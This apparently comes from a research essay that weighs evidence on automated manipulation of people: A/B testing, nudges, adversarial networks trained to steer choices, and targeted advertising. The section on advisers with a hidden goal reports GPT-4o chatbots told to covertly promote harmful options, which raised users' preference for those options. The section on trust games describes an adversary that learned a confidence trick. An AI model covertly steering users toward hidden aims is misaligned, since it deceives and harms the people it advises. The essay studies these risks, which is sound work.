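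Tests also exaggerate the gains of real winners, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose the company gives each version 50,000 views instead of 314,000, and one version truly raises clicks from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent. In a test that small, luck alone often moves the result by 0.1 percentage points, so a version must beat the old one by at least 0.17 points to count as a winner. The improved version passes only about one time in five. When it does, its measured gain averages about 0.22 points, more than double the true gain.

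Kohavi and colleagues (2026) document an extreme case. Three marketing researchers had reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that rounding the square corners of a website's buttons and other elements raised the click rate by 55 per cent in a test of 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large websites with about 7.1 million users in all, and measured gains of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent. Even after combining the results, they could not rule out that rounded corners have no effect. If the true gain is 0.21 per cent, their best estimate, a statistically significant positive result from a test as small as the original would overstate it by a factor of more than 200 on average.

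Anyone who reads that an algorithm has found a message with a huge effect should therefore ask how many versions it tried, how many people saw each one, and whether anyone tested the winner again on new people.

### A few ideas bring most of the gains

An average success rate can hide large differences between successes. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) argue that the best way to search depends on whether most of the benefit comes from typical ideas or from rare, unpredictable big ones. Their 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, covers 1,466 tests at Bing, averaging about 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

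This measure changed by 0.001 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.063 per cent, but the best result was a gain of 1.525 per cent. That is 24 standard deviations from the average, which would practically never happen if the effects followed a bell curve. Faulty experiments can produce such extreme results, so the team first discarded tests that showed signs of technical problems. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the study as finding that the top 2 per cent of ideas brought 74.8 per cent of the gains.

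In a fat-tailed distribution like this one, very large effects are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. Far from the average, the chance that an idea's effect exceeds *x* follows

$$P(\text{effect} > x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Azevedo and colleagues estimated α at 1.15 for Bing's main measure, which makes ideas ten times as good about one-fourteenth as common. If α were 4, they would be one ten-thousandth as common.

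This is why a fat tail favours many small tests. The views needed to check one version for a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent would be enough to check 100 versions for a rise to 3.0 per cent. If click gains followed Bing's pattern, the company would find about seven times as many successes with the 100 small tests as with the single large one, and each success would be ten times as large. It would also get two or three false winners, which it could rule out with a few thousand more views each. If α were 4, the company would almost always find nothing with the 100 small tests and would do better to study one promising idea carefully. In the team's model, the advantage of many small tests ends at an α of 3.

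They estimate that a Bing test with 1 million users would capture 75 per cent of the value of a test with 20 million. Testing 20 per cent more ideas on the same total number of users would raise the overall gain by about 18 per cent if the extra ideas were as good as the others. That is likely, because Bing's screening before live tests seemed to predict success poorly.

In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) modelled the effects in three Netflix programmes as bell curves centred near zero, which have no fat tail. They too concluded that if tests cost nothing, the company should run many more of them, with fewer users in each. The advice was less clear-cut once they counted the costs of testing.

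These results support part of Trevor's argument. A company that can test cheaply benefits from trying many ideas without knowing in advance which will work, and occasionally finds one far better than the rest. But the fat tails at Bing appeared in measures of immediate behaviour. For two measures of long-term engagement, Azevedo and colleagues estimated α at about 4, so big successes were much rarer. Lasting changes in what people believe or want seem more like the long-term measures than like success in a single search, although nobody has estimated an α for beliefs. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying their Bing results to very different settings.

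### Upworthy's headline tests

Most companies keep their experiments secret, but a large collection from Upworthy is public. Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, repackaged videos and stories about social issues so that they would spread on Facebook. It tested several combinations of headline and picture for each article. *When curiosity gaps backfire* gives an example of Upworthy's style. One video had a plain caption saying only that a man named Zach Wahls was talking about family. The site renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and it drew 17 million views.

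*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) presents the records of 32,487 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 versions, 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. Upworthy's editors watched the results come in and stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough. They did not calculate sample sizes beforehand, and the "significance" score on their screens was not a proper statistical test.

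The average version got about 3,600 views, and about 1.5 per cent of viewers clicked. By the rule above, a test of two versions with that many views can reliably detect a rise from 1.5 to about 2.3 per cent, but not a much smaller one. Upworthy could therefore detect a version that did much better than the others, which is the aim of running many small tests, but it must often have picked a winner by luck when versions performed similarly.

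Researchers can detect much smaller effects by pooling thousands of these tests. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) counted positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. At the average click rate of 1.39 per cent, one negative word adds about 0.03 percentage points, or one extra click per 3,100 views. Detecting an effect this small in a single test would take more than 2 million views per version.

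The year after that study appeared, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in an *Author Correction* that 7,004 of the experiments, or 22 per cent, had probably not assigned headlines at random. They blamed a fault in the software that stored copies of busy pages, and advised researchers to exclude those experiments. This advice came too late for Robertson and colleagues, so their exact percentages deserve some caution.

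Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained a small language model on click data from the Upworthy archive up to September 2014 and tested it on later headlines. Given two headlines for the same article, it picked the one with more clicks 86.5 per cent of the time. Without this training, the same model scored 53.7 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The much larger Claude Opus 5.5, also without this training, scored 72.1 per cent. A simple program that looked only at single words and pairs of words scored 69.4 per cent.

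The trained model's 86.5 per cent is well above the 57 per cent that AdLlama's reward model reached on pairs of advertisements, partly because Jung and An used only pairs with a clear winner. When their trained model had to pick the best of all the headlines in a test, about four, it succeeded 46.1 per cent of the time. The archive still shows that a company with tens of thousands of old tests need not search blindly, because it can predict which new versions are worth testing. The predictions are sometimes far off, as when Meta's predictor ranked the best promotional email 19th out of 50.

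Most of what this work has found so far is familiar. Newspaper editors were saying "if it bleeds, it leads" long before anyone counted negative words. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), AI agents proposed their own explanations of why some headlines win. One was that words such as "secret" and "shocking" arouse curiosity, which tabloid editors already knew. A model that predicts clicks may also rely on patterns that nobody has described, but the published results from Upworthy do not include a new weakness in human thinking.

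Upworthy's tricks also seem to have become less effective over time. Robertson and colleagues found that click rates fell steeply over the period the archive covers, and suggested that this style of headline worked best while it was new to readers. Changes in the audience or the page layout may explain some of the fall. Other publishers copied the style, and in 2016 Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less of it. Someone who finds a successful trick may have to search again once readers or platforms recognize it.

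### Nudges in journals and in government

Behavioural scientists have also tried to change what people do. A nudge changes how someone presents a choice, for example by adding a reminder or setting a different default, but leaves all the options open. Several governments have set up "nudge units" to test such changes on the public.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American nudge units. The units kept records of all their trials, including the failures. The nudges in journals raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the units' nudges. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals prefer striking results,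 and a small study can produce one only if its measured effect is large, so the winner's curse affects the whole literature.

Statisticians can try to correct for the missing failures. If small studies report much larger effects than big ones, or if results cluster just past the threshold for significance, many disappointing studies have probably gone unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) applied such corrections to a collection of more than 200 nudge studies with an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The corrected average was 0.04, with a range of uncertainty from 0.00 to 0.14. By the rule of 16, detecting an effect of 0.43 takes about 90 people per group, while detecting one of 0.04 takes 10,000. Some nudges could still work well despite the low average, and the nudge units' 1.4 points show that ordinary ones can do some good.

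Experts are poor at predicting which ones will work. In a "megastudy", many teams test their ideas at the same time on the same population. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes, designed by 30 scientists, to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. During the four weeks, 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, by 9 to 27 per cent. That success rate is much higher than in the companies' tests, but only 8 per cent of the programmes had a measurable effect afterwards. Independent judges failed to predict which would do best. In a later megastudy, 22 text messages reminded Walmart pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccination, and neither experts nor lay people predicted that the most effective would be one saying that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

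Experts do better at predicting how large an effect will be. Before Kohavi and colleagues had any results from their own tests of rounded buttons, they polled 87 people who had worked on more than ten A/B tests. The median prediction was a gain of 0.1 per cent, and the highest was 8.2 per cent. Trevor has good reason to pick winners by testing rather than by insight, but people with experience of testing expect the winning changes to have small effects.

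### Who can afford to search

A large platform can easily find small gains in clicks, but almost nobody else can. Testing 1,000 versions for a rise in click rate from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent takes about 314 million views if every version gets an equal share. That is more than half of all the views in Upworthy's archive, which took 27 months to collect. The Chinese video platform that ran the campaign against late-night viewing shows its users roughly 160 billion videos a day, so it could supply that many views in about three minutes. Either could reduce the number of views needed by using a bandit algorithm, which drops weak versions early.

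Effects on opinions are harder to test than effects on clicks, because someone has to measure the opinions. One experiment with conversational AI, discussed later, found a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Detecting a shift that small takes about 14,000 people per group, so testing 1,000 messages would mean surveying about 14 million people, unless the platform could reliably infer their views from behaviour.

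A platform also cannot find small effects by experimenting on one person. A user who watches 400 videos a day would need more than four years to provide enough views to distinguish a click rate of 2.0 per cent from one of 2.1 per cent, and would change a good deal in that time. Personal targeting therefore has to rely on what worked on similar people.

Finding a large effect takes only a small experiment. An experimenter needs about 100 people per group, few enough for a student to recruit, to detect a change from 50 to 70 per cent in how many people make some choice. If tricks that powerful were common, small laboratories would have been finding them for decades, and other researchers would have replicated the findings. Many findings did not replicate. In a well-known project that repeated 100 psychology studies, the average effect was half the original size, and only 36 per cent of the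 repeats were statistically significant. Powerful tricks that work on almost anyone must therefore be rare among the things psychologists have thought to try, though a few that nobody has tried could still exist if effect sizes have a fat-tailed distribution.

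## Testing whether a trained adversary can steer human choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports the most direct laboratory test of whether software can learn on its own to steer human choices. A blind search on live users needs an enormous number of them. The study avoided most of that need by searching on a model that imitates people and turning to real people only at the end.

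They began with records of people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions, and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next action. The network takes in a person's actions and their results one at a time, keeps a running summary of them in a few internal numbers, and gives a probability for every possible next action. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

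$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

Here π is the probability the network gave to the action *a* that person *n* took at step *t*. The step adds 0.11 to the sum if that probability was 90 per cent, and 2.30 if it was 10 per cent.

The team then froze this imitation and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer it. The adversary received the imitation's internal numbers, decided what happened next in the task, and earned reward whenever the imitation did what the researchers wanted. The trained adversary then played against real people. The imitation still tracked each person's actions, which gave the adversary an up-to-date summary of that person, but it no longer made any choices.

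Researchers can run the imitation far more often than they could test volunteers. To choose the best adversary for their first task, Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 versions at nine points in training. They ran 2,000 simulated sessions for each version at each point, or 324,000 in total.

### Two buttons with equal rewards

The first task comes from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which launched a competition to find the best way of biasing people's choices. In each of 100 trials, a person presses one of two squares on a screen. A smiling face means the press earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing.

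Before each press, the adversary sets whether each button will give a reward if pressed. It is trained to get the person to press one of them, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each button, so it can't reward only the target. But the person receives a reward only by pressing a button when a reward is assigned to it, and never learns whether the other button would have given one.

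Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the imitation to 484 people from the earlier research and tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The new people pressed the target 70 per cent of the time, although both buttons had the same number of rewards. The adversary had reached 76.4 per cent against the imitation, so it was somewhat less successful with real people. The team suggest this may be because the two groups of people differed.

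The adversary can produce unequal choices from equal rewards by controlling when they are available. It assigns rewards to the target when the person is likely to press it, and uses up the other button's rewards when the person is unlikely to find them. Suppose someone presses the target 70 times. If the adversary places the target's 25 rewards when that person has an 85 per cent chance of pressing it, the person finds about 21 of them. If it places the other button's rewards when the chance of pressing that button is only 10 per cent, the person finds two or three. The target then seems to give a reward on about 30 per cent of presses, and the other button on about 8 per cent.

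In simulated sessions, the adversary often began with a run of rewards on the target, then spaced them out, which saved rewards for later while keeping the player on the target. When the player switched to the other button, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded press of the other button. With these players, the adversary assigned a reward to the other button for the turn when they had just switched back.

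The same kind of scheme also worked on a simple learning program called a Q-learner, so the weakness is not specific to human thinking. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and adjusts it after every result. An adversary trained against Q-learners got them to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time. Anyone who learns only from the results of their own choices can be misled if somebody else controls which results they see.

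Each adversary also exploited weaknesses particular to the kind of learner it was trained on, and what it had learned hardly helped against the other kind. When the team set the adversary trained on human data against a Q-learner, the bias dropped to 55.2 per cent. When they set the adversary trained on a Q-learner against the imitation of humans, the bias was only 58.1 per cent.

### A hand-written rival

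Trevor's argument depends on machine search finding what human insight would miss. The two-button task allows a rough check, because people entered hand-designed rivals in the competition. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the winner, which they wrote themselves without training any network. They started from a hunch that people like regular patterns, and rewarded presses of the target button in a pattern that slowly changed, at first on every second press, later on every third, and so on. If the person tried the other button, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target and stuck with it.

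The 262 people who faced this algorithm, which three researchers devised, chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. That is practically the same rate as with the trained adversary, a reinforcement learner that had hundreds of thousands of simulated sessions. The two results come from separate experiments, so a small difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

That doesn't settle whether models or intuition work better in general. According to Technion UK (2025), a paper by the competition's organisers shows that mathematical models can steer choices more effectively than psychological intuition. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, 2026) studied a different setting, small teams of people and AI systems, and found that a model built on cognitive psychology did not perform much worse.

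People in the pattern experiment lost very little by being steered. They collected about 25 rewards on average, the same as someone pressing at random would expect. Those who divided their presses fairly evenly found 28, against 24.6 for the rest, a difference worth about three cents. They found more partly because the algorithm had to use up the other button's remaining rewards near the end.

### Mistakes and misplaced trust

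In the second experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another. Nine in ten of the 350 trials required a press, so pressing became a habit and holding back took effort. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It received information about how far the task had gone and how many of each shape it had used, but not about how the person was responding.

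The team trained the imitation on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary's order on 139 others. Errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7 per person. People tended to make more mistakes on the rare shape later in the task, so the adversary moved more of those trials towards the end. It did not group them all together, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert.

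An adversary that could only rearrange a fixed set of events raised the error rate from 2.7 to 3.3 per cent, or two extra mistakes in 350 trials. This is a small effect, and the team excluded anyone who made 32 errors or more. They argue that any reliable change is an achievement in such a bare task. In the button task, an adversary that controlled what people earned and adapted to each person moved choices by 20 percentage points.

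The third experiment used a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor gets 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The amount sent is tripled, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee returns a third of that, both players end the round with 20, while returning nothing leaves the investor with 10 and the trustee with 30.

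The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The model imitating human investors had been trained on data from 232 people whose trustee returned amounts at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment, which gives a selfish trustee a reason to be generous for a while. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid a lot early on, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it sometimes returned 75 per cent to encourage them to invest more. It earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

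Fraudsters have long used this method on investors, but the software found it without instruction. It used data from 232 people and a model of their behavior that, according to Dezfouli and colleagues, had only three internal units. Automated search can therefore rediscover a real confidence trick with little data and a small model, at least when the only possible moves are five sizes of repayment.

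The same method also trained a second adversary, which was rewarded for making the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. In a test on 155 people, it produced a smaller gap than either the random or the selfish trustee. Like the selfish trustee, it repaid generously early on, because it could equalize earnings only if people invested enough. Someone who sends fewer than 5 units ends the round ahead even if the trustee returns nothing.

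### An audit for rigged rewards

The later paper *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether an outsider could detect this kind of steering from records of behaviour. It examines the two-button and space-bar tasks with a much smaller network of four internal units. The network is small enough for the researchers to work out where a person's preferences would settle if the same thing kept happening, for instance if they repeatedly pressed one button and never got a reward. Mathematicians call such a state a fixed point, or an attractor if nearby states drift towards it.

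For unrewarded presses of one button, the fixed point moved from log-odds of −0.24 (a probability of about 44 per cent) under ordinary conditions to +1.11 (about 75 per cent) under the adversary. This suggests that people who would ordinarily have drifted away from an unrewarding button kept pressing it. George and colleagues found no significant change in how people responded to rewarded presses. This fits the adversary's tactic of spacing out rewards on the target button, which works only if people tolerate the gaps.

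The study's tasks match those of Dezfouli and colleagues, who made their data public, and its new model replaces the type of network they used. The study is therefore probably a reanalysis of their experiments rather than a test on new people. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lists it twice with different abstracts, which suggests workshop papers. These usually get lighter review than a conference's main papers.

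Part of the shift may also come from how the adversary schedules rewards. It tends to withhold them from the target when the person is already committed, so an unrewarded press is a sign that the person was going to press again anyway. In a network with four units, this pattern may partly show up as a change in the person. The space-bar results call for similar caution. The fixed point for the rare shape changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, but people in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment made only about two extra mistakes.

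George and colleagues report that 36 per cent of people resisted the adversary, and that these people started out close to indifferent. Across individuals, the starting fixed point correlated at −0.60 with susceptibility, so it accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation (0.60²); the match with the share of resisters is a coincidence. They conclude that one could identify vulnerable people before any manipulation begins.

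Such a correlation can arise almost automatically. If susceptibility means how far a person's fixed point moved, and everyone ended up in roughly the same place wherever they started, the people who started lowest would have moved furthest. If everyone ended up in exactly the same place, the slope would be −1, which is close to the reported −0.86. A convincing test would measure people first, predict who will be susceptible, and then expose them to the adversary.

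The proposed audit fits the small network to each user's behaviour log, calculates the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags users whose value lies outside the normal range. George and colleagues call this deployable, and it might be in a game or shopping app with clear choices and payouts. On a news feed, an auditor would first have to decide what counts as an unrewarded choice, and then find users whom nobody had steered in order to establish the normal range. A 95 per cent range would also wrongly flag 5 million of 100 million unmanipulated users. Comparing the average user under two versions of a feed would avoid that problem, but it could not tell individuals that someone had manipulated them.

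### Images that fool machines

Machine vision has a closer analogue of the "zero-day". An engineer can calculate a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes a network label a picture of an elephant with great confidence as a clock, while a person still sees an elephant. If human vision had such flaws, a feed could exploit them without users noticing.

People are slightly sensitive to the same patterns. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph might show something else entirely, but one version had been altered to push machines towards classifying it as a cat. With no time limit, people picked that version about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance.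 The three experiments of this kind had nearly 400 participants each.

In one experiment, both versions of the picture had changes towards a wrong answer, such as sheep in one and chair in the other. People still tended to choose the version changed towards the object in the question, so the changes did more than make one picture look worse. The experimenters had to design the question so that the picture's real content could not decide the answer. Otherwise the content overwhelms the faint pattern, and people name what the picture actually shows.

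*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) shows how easily such an effect can look bigger than it is. An earlier study used images that look like nonsense to people but that machines label confidently, and reported that about 90 per cent of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. In the version with 48 possible labels, matching the machine on two of 48 images was enough to count as agreement. On average, people matched it on about 10 per cent of images, compared with 2 per cent by guessing, and none of 335 participants matched it on a majority.

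The choice of wrong answers also mattered, because people were making sensible guesses from colour and shape. Agreement with the machine was 49.8 per cent when the labels were random, but fell to 28.5 per cent when Dujmović and colleagues offered only labels that suited the visible features. Guessing would give 25 per cent. For example, one image that the machine classified as a volcano contained a glowing orange curve, and the labels offered were lighter, missile, table lamp and volcano.

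These experiments count against the idea that human perception has hidden switches like those of an image classifier. They are weaker evidence about what a determined search could find, because the engineers designed the patterns to fool machines and only afterwards showed them to people. Veerabadran and colleagues mention an earlier project that built its patterns from a model of macaque brain cells. Those patterns swayed both monkeys and people, but the changes to the pictures were not subtle.

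### Advisers with a hidden goal

Language gives an adversary many more possible moves than two buttons do. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers asked 233 people to discuss invented dilemmas with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some chose between products such as fitness trackers, and others between ways of handling problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated all four from 1 to 10 before and after talking with the chatbot for at least ten turns.

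One group had a neutral chatbot as an adviser. The researchers gave the second group's chatbot the hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and gave the third group's chatbot the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. All the chatbots received their user's scores on a short personality test.

The hidden goal had a large effect. In the product dilemmas, when the adviser had a hidden goal, the odds that a person rated the promoted option above the good one were 5.24 times as high as with the neutral adviser, and 7.96 times as high when it also had the catalogue. In the emotional dilemmas, the ratios were 5.52 and 5.71. These ratios compare odds rather than percentages, so if 20 per cent of people with the neutral adviser had preferred the harmful option, a ratio of 5.24 would raise that to about 57 per cent.

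The researchers found no clear evidence that the catalogue of tricks made the chatbot more effective overall. An ordinary commercial model given a harmful instruction did about as well without it, and none of the chatbots had learned from the participants' earlier behaviour. These results are a problem for any theory in which the danger comes from discovering new psychological weaknesses.

But participants had little reason to resist. The products were imaginary and unbranded, so participants could not look up reviews or draw on past experience. They were judging for a made-up user, would not be spending that user's money, and had come to the experiment to get advice from an AI. Following advice in those conditions is more like ordinary trust than losing control of one's mind. The researchers call the findings preliminary and note that the scenarios were hypothetical and low-stakes.

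### From the laboratory to a feed

The adversary with the largest measured effect on behaviour, a shift of 20 percentage points, set the reward for every button press. No social media feed has that much power over its users. A feed can select the next video but can't control whether the user finds it funny, and the user can close the app, ask a friend or check another site. The participants had no such way to find out what the other button would have earned them.

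However, a feed controls much of the evidence that users see, and control over evidence is what made equal buttons look unequal. A feed that showed someone every success of one political party and every failure of another could mislead them in a similar way, even if each post was true and the person reasoned well. Field experiments are needed to find out whether real feeds have such effects.

The method also needs a good imitation of its targets. That was feasible with two buttons or five repayments, but a feed draws on thousands of posts, and its users are influenced by moods, friends and memories that no log contains. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary may push the imitation into situations unlike anything in its training data, where its predictions about people become unreliable. They suggest testing the result on people, retraining the imitation on the new data and repeating,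 and they conjecture that this will often work. A platform could do this at a scale no laboratory can match. Researchers already build user simulators for recommender systems, though mostly to train or check those systems.

Low stakes and short sessions could bias the results in opposite directions. People who stand to lose a cent may not bother to look for a trick, and might be more careful with their savings. But a session of 100 presses gives an adversary only minutes to learn about someone, while a platform has years.

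The button and trust experiments measured only what people did while the adversary was paying them. Nobody asked the 157 participants afterwards which button they thought was better, or brought them back a week later to see which one they would press. Someone who pressed the left button 70 times for a few cents may not have formed a lasting opinion of it. Changing how someone votes or whom they trust would require an effect that lasts after the rewards stop.

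## Measuring what feeds and targeted messages do to real users

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts in people's news feeds to see whether their own posts would change. It experimented on 689,003 users without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University during the experiment.

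The software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and classed negative posts in the same way. Each time a user in one group loaded their feed, the software left out each positive post with a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, depending on the user. In another group it did this to negative posts. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

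People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words, or one per 25 posts, since their posts averaged about 40 words. This was an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Hiding negative posts reduced negative words by a similar amount. In both cases, people also used slightly more words of the opposite kind. The paper reports the smallest of these effects as 0.001 standard deviations, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.01, so the published figure is probably a mistake.

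By the rule of 16, detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 40,000 people per group. Facebook's experiment had about 155,000 per group, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that anyone's mood changed, because the experiment counted words rather than asking people how they felt. Someone might tone down a cheerful post because others seem gloomy. Kramer and colleagues answer that imitation alone cannot explain why people wrote more positive words when they saw fewer negative posts.

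The paper argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell's ethics board had decided that its rules did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After the study caused an outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern*. He accepted that American rules on human-subjects research did not bind a private company, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. In Relias Media's *Special Report*, the bioethicist Eric Meslin warned that attacking Facebook could drive such research underground. The later feed experiments described below used volunteers, who knew they were being studied.

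### Predicting personality from likes

Facebook's experiment used the same crude rule on everybody. A platform might achieve more if it knew who would respond to what, and likes reveal something about that. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their likes through a Facebook app, many of whom had also taken a personality test. The researchers made a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked. They then compressed the columns into 100 components, each a pattern of likes that tend to occur together, and predicted each trait with a weighted sum:

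$$\text{trait} = \alpha + \beta_1C_1 + \beta_2C_2 + \dots + \beta_{100}C_{100}$$

Each *C* is a user's score on one component, and the software estimates α and the β weights from other users' data. The predictions correlated at 0.43 with people's scores for openness to experience and at 0.40 with their scores for extraversion, so they accounted for 18 and 16 per cent of the variation. The openness prediction is stronger than it sounds, because the openness scores of people who took the same questionnaire twice correlated at only 0.50.

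The study also reports that the model distinguished Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases". This means that, given one randomly chosen Democrat and one randomly chosen Republican, the model can tell which is which 85 per cent of the time, not that it correctly labels 85 per cent of all users. Some of the useful likes had no obvious connection with the trait. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Andrejevic had expected data mining to find such unexplained correlations. However, being able to predict someone's traits doesn't mean being able to change what they do.

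### Matching advertisements to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested whether advertisements work better when they suit the reader's personality in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their likes. For instance, liking "Making People Laugh" suggested that a user was extraverted, and liking the science-fiction series "Stargate" suggested introversion.

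Their first experiment advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The researchers showed extraverted and introverted audiences both advertisements designed for extraverts and advertisements designed for introverts. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. About 15 people in 100,000 bought something when the advertisement matched the audience, compared with 10 in 100,000 when it did not. This is a relative increase of 54 per cent, but only one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. Click rates were the same for matching and mismatched advertisements, so the difference arose after people had clicked.

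A second experiment, for a crossword app, reached 84,176 people. Matching raised installations by about 30 per cent on average, but only people low in openness responded clearly. In the third, 0.37 per cent of a mostly introverted audience installed a game after seeing a message written for introverts ("Phew! Hard day?"), against 0.32 per cent for the company's usual message. The experiment had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the new message may simply have been better for people in general, although Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that this wasn't the only reason.

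Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a 2018 letter to the same journal that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook decides who within it sees each advertisement. It holds an auction for every available space, and the winner depends partly on Facebook's estimate of how likely the user is to respond. The extraverts who saw one advertisement may therefore have differed from the extraverts who saw the other.

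When so few people buy, small differences between audiences could greatly affect the results. Suppose keen shoppers buy at a rate of 50 in 100,000 and everybody else at 5 in 100,000. An audience with 11 per cent keen shoppers would then make about 10 purchases per 100,000 people, and one with 22 per cent about 15, even if the wording had no effect. But this would explain the first experiment only if the software had found more keen shoppers for both advertisements when they matched the audience. This is possible, since the software learns who responds to which advertisement, but Matz and colleagues replied that it was highly unlikely.

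Gordon later helped measure the problem with data from Meta. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests of advertising campaigns and compared the people who saw each version on 86 characteristics, including age, sex and the numbers Meta uses to summarize a user's interests. The two audiences differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations in 22 per cent of these comparisons. The figure was 0.16 per cent in Meta's other kind of test, which compares users who may see an advertisement with similar users who may not.

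Four of the five authors work for Meta, at least part-time. They regard the uneven delivery as useful to advertisers, who want to know how a campaign will do with the software's help. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) also advises advertisers to keep using these tests to predict what will work on the same platform. The tests do not show whether the words themselves changed anyone's mind. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests that gave every version identical settings, but their main sample included only three such tests.

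### What investigators concluded about Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, made personality targeting notorious. The company obtained Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic who had collected it through an app. Its leaders boasted that they could influence voters.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated for three years and reported its final conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. It examined 42 computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. The company bought large amounts of commercial data, mostly about American voters, and combined it with Kogan's. It built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and some of its staff were worried about the leadership's public claims about its influence.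 The ICO found that the company took no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the European Union.

Cambridge Analytica had advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reports that this may have been an exaggeration. One estimate in the ICO's letter is that the purchased data contained more than 130 billion data points, which would be about 565 for each of 230 million people.

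Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty over the data abuses, and Alexander Nix, a director of the company behind Cambridge Analytica, was banned from running companies for seven years. The ICO investigated how the company handled data but did not run an experiment to test whether its messages changed votes. The ICO's findings undermine the company's boasts, which were the main reason to believe it had unusual influence, but they do not prove that its advertising had no effect.

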